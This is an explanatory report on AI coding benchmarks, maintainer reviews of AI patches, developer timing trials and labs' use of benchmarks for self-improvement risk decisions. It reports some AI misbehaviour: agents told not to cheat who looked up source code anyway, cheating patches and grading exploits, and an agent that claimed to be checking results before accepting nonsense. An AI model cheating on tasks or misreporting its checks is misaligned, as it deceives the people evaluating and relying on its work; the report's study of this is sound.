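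Broken installations are an unlikely reason for low scores, because the automated checks require the gold patch to pass in the same environment. The checks don't show whether an issue is clear or its tests are fair. Nebius trained a model to predict both, using the labels from OpenAI's 2024 review. The model was right about clarity 79% of the time, but about 80% of the issues it was tested on were clear, so labeling every issue clear would have been about as accurate. It was right about the fairness of tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common answer. Nebius acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores.

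### Why scores fell on newer issues

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both benchmarks. It resolved 43.20% of the issues in Verified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. Because the agent, model and settings were the same, the 24-point gap has to come from the tasks or from the model's exposure to them during training.

Most of it probably comes from human review, which Verified had and SWE-bench-Live did not. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled between the original SWE-bench and Verified, from 16% to 33.2%, although both sets consist of old issues from the same projects. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lost the same proportion of its score on an unreviewed set, it would have scored about

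43.2% × (16 / 33.2) ≈ 21%.

This estimate is rough, since a stronger model in a different scaffold might lose less. But it is within 2 points of the actual score on SWE-bench-Live, without assuming any contamination.

Reviewing also tends to leave tasks with shorter fixes. About a third of Verified's tasks need only one or two lines changed, while the median fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24. The size of the fix strongly affected OpenHands' success rate on SWE-bench-Live. It solved 48% of the tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% of those that changed three or more files or over a hundred lines, and none that changed seven or more files.

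Zhang and colleagues split their tasks by project to look for overfitting. The agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 issues from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the 1,103 issues from other projects, even though the other projects were smaller. They took this as support for overfitting, but the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a 4-point difference could be due to chance. The difference is also far too small to explain the gap with Verified.

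The age of an issue made little difference within any of these benchmarks. On SWE-bench-Live, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on issues from early 2024 through early 2025, although the model came out in February 2025 and could not have trained on the newest ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the same model resolved 42% of issues from 2021 or earlier and 46% of those from 2024. On SWE-bench Multimodal, SWE-agent with GPT-4o did better on issues resolved after the model's training data ended than on earlier ones.

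These results suggest that a fix's presence somewhere on GitHub does not help a model much. They are weaker evidence about Verified, because its tasks are more exposed than ordinary fixes. People have copied them into other datasets, discussed them and published agents' solutions to them. The experiment that disguised Verified's code is better evidence of how that exposure affects scores, since it kept each task the same.

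SWE-rebench offers another way to look for contamination, which is to compare how far different models fall. Harder tasks should lower every score but mostly keep the order. All seven open-weight models that Nebius compared in 2025 scored lower on its March and April issues than on Verified:

| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
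| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The models rank in almost the same order on both sets, which is consistent with the new tasks being harder or less carefully checked. Llama 4 Maverick overtakes Llama 3.3 70B on the new issues, but its one-point lead could be chance. The two DeepSeek versions also swap places. The later one was 4.5 points ahead on Verified but no better on the new issues. Nebius thought contamination might have inflated some of the Verified scores, and the DeepSeek pair is the most suggestive case. However, DeepSeek could also have improved the model in ways that suit Verified, and the new set was small enough for chance to hide a modest gain.

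### Scores on issues from 2026

By early 2026, several models had nearly identical scores on Verified, but their scores on new issues differed more. The Verified scores below are CodeSOTA's and come from different scaffolds. The January scores are from AI-Radar and the February ones are from a report on *SWE-rebench*'s update.

| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2026 (48 tasks) | SWE-rebench, February 2026 (57 tasks) |
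|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | not listed | 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort on SWE-rebench) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 64.4% |

The same models gained 13 to 15 points in a month, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 gained almost 21, from 42.1% to 62.8%. The testing method had changed along with the tasks. AI Productivity, a site that reviews AI tools, reports that Nebius removed an 80-step limit in February and took worked demonstrations out of the prompt. Even before then, Gemini 3 Pro's score had fallen from 56.5% in December to the 46.7% listed in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. With about 50 tasks a month, a few hard ones can move every score, so a trend line through the monthly results would be misleading.

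Comparisons within a month are more useful, because every model gets the same tasks and the same scaffold. MiniMax M2.5, another open-weight model, was less than a point behind Claude Opus 4.6 on Verified but 12 points behind in January and 11 in February. Contamination could produce this pattern, and so could a scaffold that suited MiniMax on Verified. A simpler explanation is that models of different ability bunched up below Verified's 83.6% ceiling, which comes from its unfair tests. All four Verified scores are just under that ceiling, while the new issues still left room to tell the models apart.

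The February round came before the models that score above 90% on Verified, so it cannot show whether their gains carry over to new issues. Opus 4.8 scored 6 points higher than Opus 4.6 in Cursor's restricted runs on Multilingual, which suggests that some of the later progress extends beyond Verified.

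## Academic tests of other programming work

Every benchmark described so far asks for a patch that resolves an existing issue. Programmers also configure machines, start new projects, speed up slow code and write tests, and a system working alone would have to do those jobs too. Researchers have built benchmarks for each of these jobs. Nearly all of them still grade the work by running it, so some of SWE-bench's faults recur in new forms.

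### Operating a computer through a command line

Terminal-Bench, which Stanford University and the Laude Institute released in May 2025, gives an agent a Linux command line and a task to complete. The first version had 80 tasks, such as configuring a network or analyzing data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a Docker container to work in, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach. When the agent stops, the tests check its results, which may be edited code, a trained model, or a compiled program. The agent can use any method to produce them.

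One early Terminal-Bench task gave the agent a Raman spectrum, a chart of light intensity that chemists use to identify materials, and asked it to fit curves to two known peaks. Scientists usually give these peaks' positions in wavenumbers, but the file used wavelengths in nanometers. The Terminal-Bench team describes a run in which the agent looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumbers and got nonsense, including peaks with negative heights. The agent said it was checking the results, then accepted them. An agent working alone has to catch this kind of mistake. SWE-bench tests that skill only indirectly, because each task begins with a person's report of what is wrong or missing.

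Claude Opus 4 scored 43.2% on the first version of Terminal-Bench, the lowest score on Anthropic's model card for the Claude 4 launch (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Version 2.0, a harder set of 89 tasks, followed in November 2025. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*). That is 31%, close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* sorts the faults into three kinds: outside software that had changed since the task was written, limits too tight for valid solutions to finish, and instructions that did not match the tests. People had written these tasks specifically to test agents, so careful writing alone does not prevent unfair tests.

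Version 2.1 repaired the 28 tasks in May 2026. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues compared stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The team also published a breakdown by task, which OpenAI did not do after its 2026 audits.

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% on version 2.1, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and Vals no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Version 3.0 has 74 harder tasks, which leave more room for scores to improve. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Agents now submit formal proofs, circuit designs and music scores as well as code. The benchmark software copies their output files into a separate container for grading, which the Terminal-Bench team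 says prevents many forms of cheating.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. The team removed eight, two because all the latest models it considered had solved them in all five attempts, and two because solutions had become public. It fixed 19 others, gave agents eight hours per task, and reset the memory and processing limits, which had affected scores on version 2.0. Marten explains that a change to the first version number now means users must run the agents again, while a change to the second means they only need to regrade the agents' old work.

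The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). Each task counts for 1.5 percentage points, so the first and third models are about two tasks apart.

Removing tasks that every model solves keeps the benchmark useful for ranking, but a score of 67% then doesn't mean that a model can do 67% of ordinary command-line work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' real workflows, and that high scores may not show competence at routine jobs. Terminal-Bench's main advantage over SWE-bench as a test of autonomy is that it covers a wider range of work. An agent has to install tools, keep long processes running and judge unfamiliar kinds of output, although someone else has still decided exactly what it should produce.

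### Building a program from nothing

A SWE-bench task starts from a design that other people settled years ago. Commit0, from 2024, also keeps the existing design, but it erases the contents of every function and class in 54 Python libraries. The model has to write them again, and its score is the share of each library's own tests that pass. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) object in *ProgramBench* that the model never has to decide how to divide up a program, because it fills in an outline that is already divided.

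ProgramBench gives the agent no outline of the code it must write. Its team, from Meta, Stanford and Harvard, includes two of SWE-bench's creators. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and the user documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. It can use any programming language and any design. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and FFmpeg, which processes video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. Each run lasts up to six hours, without internet access.

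The agent experiments with the program to learn what it does. For example, to rebuild a tool that sorts lines of text, it might run the original on an empty file, then on a file with duplicate lines, and write code that gives the same output.

An AI agent also wrote the hidden tests. It had access to the original source code, and it ran the program on many inputs and recorded the outputs as the correct answers. It kept adding tests to reach code that the earlier ones had missed. Yang and colleagues threw out any test that the original program did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program, compared with 52 per task on SWE-bench.

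This method largely solves the problem of overly strict tests. If a test requires an exact error message, for example, the model can run the original program on the same input and read the message. A check of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option. Weak tests are harder to rule out. In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests, but a test can run a faulty line and still pass.

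In May 2026, none of the nine models tested completely rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%).

Part of the gap between passing tests and solving tasks is arithmetic. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and that the results are independent. The chance of passing them all is

0.99⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0004,

or about once in 2,300 attempts. Real failures come in clusters, because one missing feature can fail dozens of tests, so the true odds would be better. Even so, a score of 0% is compatible with programs that mostly work. The share of tests passed can mislead in the other direction. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test may reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share does not reliably track how much of a program works. They recommend it only for comparing models.

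The agents' behavior is better evidence of their autonomy than either score. They could decide when to stop, and in 98.1% of runs they submitted their program before reaching a limit, but none of these programs passed every test. GPT 5.4 used a median of just 17 commands. The agents had the original program, so they could have found many of the remaining differences by running both versions. SWE-bench rarely gives agents such a good way to check their work, so it is harder to tell there whether they stopped too early.

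The models also designed their programs differently than people do. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, while the original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Shorter code may be an improvement, but a program packed into a few files can be hard to extend. ProgramBench does not score design or measure speed.

Memorization is a problem here too, because the source code of all 200 programs is public. Yang and colleagues tried to make recall less useful by forbidding models from using each program's original language. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved, perhaps because the rule pushed them towards languages they were better at. The experiment therefore can't show how much memorization helps.

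The researchers also gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the rates are rough. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also allows internet access but tells models not to look for solutions, and its team found this instruction "surprisingly effective". The difference may be due to the source code of a famous program being much easier to find than the answer to a newly written task.

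Vetto, which builds tasks of this kind, audited ProgramBench and then made its own set of 50 tasks. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is meant to correct four faults: duplicate tests that reward the same behavior several times, environments that leak the answer, tasks that an agent can pass by exploiting the grading, and unfair tests. Five AI models make up to 15 separate attempts in total to write tests for each program, and Vetto merges the tests that overlap. AI judges look for the remaining faults, but people make the final decisions.

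The May results are too old to show what current models can do. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), from November, has 69 tasks in which agents must keep building on their own code. In 34 of them, the agent starts with an empty or skeleton workspace and must build a complete working system in the first step. The reference solution for one of these, a PHP interpreter, has about 37,000 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of all 69 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 6.9%. These tasks are closer to a real project than ProgramBench's because an agent's early design decisions affect its later work.

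### Speed, tests, security and contests

GSO and SWE-fficiency test whether an agent can make existing code run faster without changing what it does, and compare the speedup with a human expert's. The agent usually has to find the slow part itself, but there is little doubt about what the code should do because, as Yang and colleagues point out, benchmarks of this kind start from a known specification that the agent must preserve.

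In SWT-Bench, the agent reads an issue and writes a test instead of a fix. The test should fail on the faulty code and pass once someone has fixed it. An agent needs this skill to check its own repairs, but SWE-bench measures it only through the final patch. In BaxBench, a model writes the backend of a web application, which is then subjected to both functional tests and attacks. Code can handle every expected request correctly and still let an intruder in, which ordinary tests of the kind SWE-bench uses would miss.

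In CodeClash, different agents write programs that compete against each other over several rounds, and the agents revise their code between rounds. Their only instruction is to win, so they have to work out what to improve. This is closer to open-ended work than fixing an issue that already describes the fault, though a contest, unlike most software projects, has a clear winner.

### Changes written by experts

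*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic task as SWE-bench, changing an existing project, but its requests and tests do not come from GitHub's history. Instead, Toptal, a company with a network of freelance engineers, had experts write new tasks for projects they knew well. The 100 tasks it kept come from 17 experts and cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages.

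The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, roughly thirty times as many as the median SWE-bench fix. A request must describe what the change should achieve without prescribing how to write it. The agent may have to discover a project's unwritten conventions, but tasks must not depend on facts missing from the repository.

Each task has its own marking scheme, with criteria whose weights add up to 1. An author can mark some criteria as "blockers", which a change must meet to score above a set cap. Some tasks also have "gates", conditions that a change must meet to score anything. If *cᵢ* is the mark on criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, *wᵢ* is its weight and *k* is the cap, then:

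- If any gate fails, the score is 0.
- If the gates pass but a blocker fails, the score is the smaller of Σ*wᵢcᵢ* and *k*.
- Otherwise, the score is Σ*wᵢcᵢ*.

A change that earns 0.85 on its criteria keeps that score if it meets all the conditions, drops to 0.60 if it fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60, and scores 0 if it breaks a gate by editing the project's own tests.

Toptal also tested the marking schemes. The author's solution must score 1, while the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment must score 0. Many tasks have further control patches: a different but valid solution that must pass (35 tasks), a patch that cheats and must fail (30 tasks), and a lazy or empty patch that must score low (42 tasks). SWE-bench checks its marking against only one correct answer, the gold patch.

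The other 65 tasks have no alternative solution to check against, and an independent audit of the marking is still only planned. In one task, which adds an export feature to a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be very hard, but such low and similar scores could also come from a fault in the marking.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, each averaged over five attempts per task. The gap is small enough to be chance. Both figures include partial credit, and far fewer attempts were fully successful:

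| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 127 |

Astra solved the most tasks on all five attempts, the measure that matters most for unsupervised work, although its average is lower. Opus 5.5 would be better for someone who can run several attempts and pick a good one.

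Opus 5.5's average also benefits from a choice about which attempts to count. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded attempts that reached the limit on steps or output and ran them again, including 27 by Opus 5.5. An agent that runs out of budget has failed to finish the job alone. If those attempts had scored zero, Opus 5.5's average would have been roughly

67.3% × 500 / 527 ≈ 63.9%,

almost the same as Astra's. This is the harshest assumption, since some of the unfinished work might have earned partial credit.

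Blockers and gates lowered the scores of about one attempt in ten. On a task about canceling jobs in Asynq, a queue system, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while the generally weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. A model with a high average can therefore still get one type of change wrong every time.

The final 100 tasks were the ones that were difficult for current models, so 67.3% is not an estimate of how much expert work Opus 5.5 could do. Including easier tasks would have raised the scores.

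### Length, freedom and leaked answers

| Benchmark | Size of a task | What the agent decides | Marking | Protection against leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Median fix of about 15 lines | Where and how to edit | All required tests must pass | None in the tasks themselves, which come from old public fixes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Up to 8 hours of work | Tools and method | Tests check the results | Specially written tasks, but public ones |
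| ProgramBench | Median program of 8,635 lines, up to 6 hours | Language and whole design | All tests must pass; share passed also reported | No internet during the test, but the original code is public |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Median solution of 471 lines | How to make the change | Partial credit with blockers and gates | Unpublished solutions, and 76 of 100 tasks private |

It is hard for a benchmark to let models choose their own design and also protect its solutions from leaks. ProgramBench can accept any design because an existing program defines the correct behavior, but these programs are open source, so models may have seen their code. The solutions in ExpertCrowd-SWE are secret because an engineer wrote each one from scratch, but this takes skilled labor, and the resulting tasks are much smaller than a whole program.

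ProgramBench lets the agent choose how to build the program but not what the program should do, because the original determines that. This limits how much autonomy the benchmark tests, since a person starting a new product has no original to consult and has to decide which features are worth having.

The tasks are also still short by a working engineer's standards. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median attempt took 80 minutes for Opus 5.5 and 36 minutes for Astra, including grading. These tasks are much better evidence about autonomy than a 15-line fix, but they do not show whether an agent could keep a project on track for weeks.

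Keeping tasks private makes the marking harder to check. Outside researchers were able to find the faults in SWE-bench because its tests were public. They can inspect the marking for only 24 of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks and have to trust Toptal for the other 76.

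## Human review and field trials: whether passing work is usable

Maintainers want code that works, but they also want it to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project, because they will have to look after it. Running an agent's code can't show whether they would want to keep it, so researchers have asked people to review agents' patches and have timed developers who use AI on their own projects.

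METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human judgment on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the task asked. The reviewers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. The reviewers did not maintain the projects, and four patches is a tiny sample.

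### Maintainers judge 296 patches

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether good patches were failing the tests. The maintainers disagreed with the test results on only one of the 27 tasks involved.

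METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. It did not tell the maintainers who had written the patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, the one fault that all four passing patches shared in 2025.

Reviewers often disagree about what good code is, so METR also measured how often these four maintainers would reject acceptable human work. The maintainers reviewed 47 of the gold patches under the same conditions and accepted 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

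The adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *t* is the average test score and *m* the average merge rate, then

*t* − *m* = 34.9 and *t* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *t* ≈ 58% and *m* ≈ 23%. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's headline finding, that they would reject roughly half of the passing patches, already allows for the human baseline.

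That baseline rests on only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true acceptance rate for human patches anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would still be sizable, at 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some gold patches as code already in their project and approved them for that reason. That would make the baseline too high and the AI patches look worse than they were.

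### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue correctly, broke other code, or was of poor quality (for example, too verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards). The kinds of mistakes that researchers have found by strengthening the tests fall under the first two reasons.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, the maintainers complained only about the quality of Opus 4's patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

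Most of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. METR asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. By the same calculation as before, about 59% of the passing AI patches were more than 80% of the way there, compared with about 85% of the human ones. Pickiness about small details therefore can't explain most of the gap.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

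METR also estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. The range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified is too narrow to make either estimate precise.

### FrontierCode

Cognition had maintainers write down their standards in advance instead of reading every patch from every new model, which would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

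The developers divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser points such as style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. Several kinds of check decide whether it meets them:

- Ordinary tests check that the change works and that older features still do.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they can detect the problem.
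- Limits on files and lines catch changes that wander beyond the task.
- A language model judges matters like readability against written instructions.

When a task has many valid solutions, another language model adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose. This should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint task.

One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, requires the agent to write a function named `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the error stream with the prefix "warning:", and to use it everywhere the project prints such a warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first through `LOG_WARNING` and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer had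 made this a blocker, so Opus scored zero.

To make the criteria fair, Lu and colleagues had each author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether it would fail. They report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, made the test harder. Its tasks come from 55% more projects than those in version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both.

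| Model, at its best effort setting | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, at its top setting, scored 49.1% on version 2.0. This is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change that fails a blocker scores 0 and no change scores more than 1, so the share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the average. By the maintainers' written criteria, at least 49% of Fable 5.2's changes were good enough to merge, and probably somewhat more.

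No maintainer reviews the finished changes, though, and Lu and colleagues do not say how often maintainers would agree with the verdict. Outsiders can't find out because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info", while it labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### Whether a rejected patch shows a lack of autonomy

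METR explicitly does not claim that an agent can't work alone if maintainers would merge fewer than half of its passing patches, mainly because the comparison with people is uneven. Human contributors had already revised many of the gold patches in review, as with the Django username fix, while the agents' patches were first drafts. A fairer baseline would be the first version that each human contributor submitted, which METR did not collect. METR suggests a future study of how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch.

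Autonomy means working without human correction, so rejections for faulty behavior are much stronger evidence against it than rejections for style. An agent can fix formatting without a reviewer by running the project's own style checker, and METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. But FrontierCode's prompts already include each project's rules on testing and style, and the best models still lose about half of the available marks. When a patch breaks something elsewhere, someone has to notice the damage before the agent can repair it.

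Standards also vary between maintainers. The adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect a stricter project or just a stricter reviewer. All three are mature projects with high standards, and many people would accept rougher code for an internal tool or a single experiment. A safety assessor would also count rough code that works as a capability. But rough code becomes a handicap on a long project, where the agent has to build on its earlier code.

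The models that METR's maintainers reviewed are also well behind the current ones. If maintainers still merged 39% of passing patches, a model that scores 95.5% on Verified would have patches merged on about 37% of the tasks, far below the human 68%. There are signs that maintainers would now merge a larger share of passing patches. On the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode, which also grades quality, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, more than twice as much, according to The Decoder. On SWE-Bench Pro, which only runs tests, the score rose by about a sixth, from 69.2% to 80.3%. This doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the tasks are different and some of the FrontierCode gain must come from fixing more of the problems correctly.

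### Timing developers with and without AI

A patch that needs repair can still save time if repairing it is quicker than starting from scratch. METR guessed that finishing a passing patch would take 26 minutes, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original work. This suggested that agents should save time, but METR's randomized trial in early 2025 found that using AI made work slower.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each issue. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each and reported their own times, including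 time spent on changes after review. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The trial measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers had predicted −24%. Economists and machine-learning experts, whom the researchers also asked, had predicted −39% and −38%. The measured result was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

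In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add, and they said it lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might well save time on smaller or less familiar projects.

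This is a result about tools from early 2025. METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
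| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls the new data very weak evidence of how much. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true saving is probably larger than the table shows. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

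*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, reanalyzes the data to try to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. This raises the estimated overall speedup from 6% to about 20%, under assumptions that the author deliberately set to favor AI.

The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that they found it useful, but the developers in the first trial also thought it was making them faster. Surveys are open to the same doubt. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their output. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

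Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI was already raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people with different jobs, so both findings could be true. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

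Company records avoid the problem of self-reports, but they have no comparison group. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still showing gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Writing more code would increase bugs per developer, but it does not explain the rise in incidents per pull request, although larger pull requests might. If AI is the cause, some of the time it saves people who submit changes is offset by extra work for those who review the changes or deal with failures.

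## Coding benchmarks in developers' safety decisions

The companies that build the strongest AI models have to ask whether a model could speed up or take over their own research, because AI might then improve faster than people could check it. OpenAI and Anthropic both used SWE-bench Verified to help answer that question when they assessed new models.

### From model autonomy to self-improvement

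OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under that version, the company rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories of risk, and could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. Unaided software engineering counted only towards Medium in the model autonomy category, so a good score on SWE-bench Verified could raise a model's rating but not block its release.

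In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for autonomy. OpenAI cited the model's better coding and research engineering, but kept it below High because it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and replaced model autonomy with a category called AI self-improvement, which covers the use of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. That threshold concerns the pace of a company's research, which a set of separate bug fixes can't measure. OpenAI still ran Verified, alongside tests closer to its researchers' jobs.

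One of these applied SWE-bench's format to pull requests by OpenAI employees. The code was private, so models could not have memorized the fixes from GitHub.

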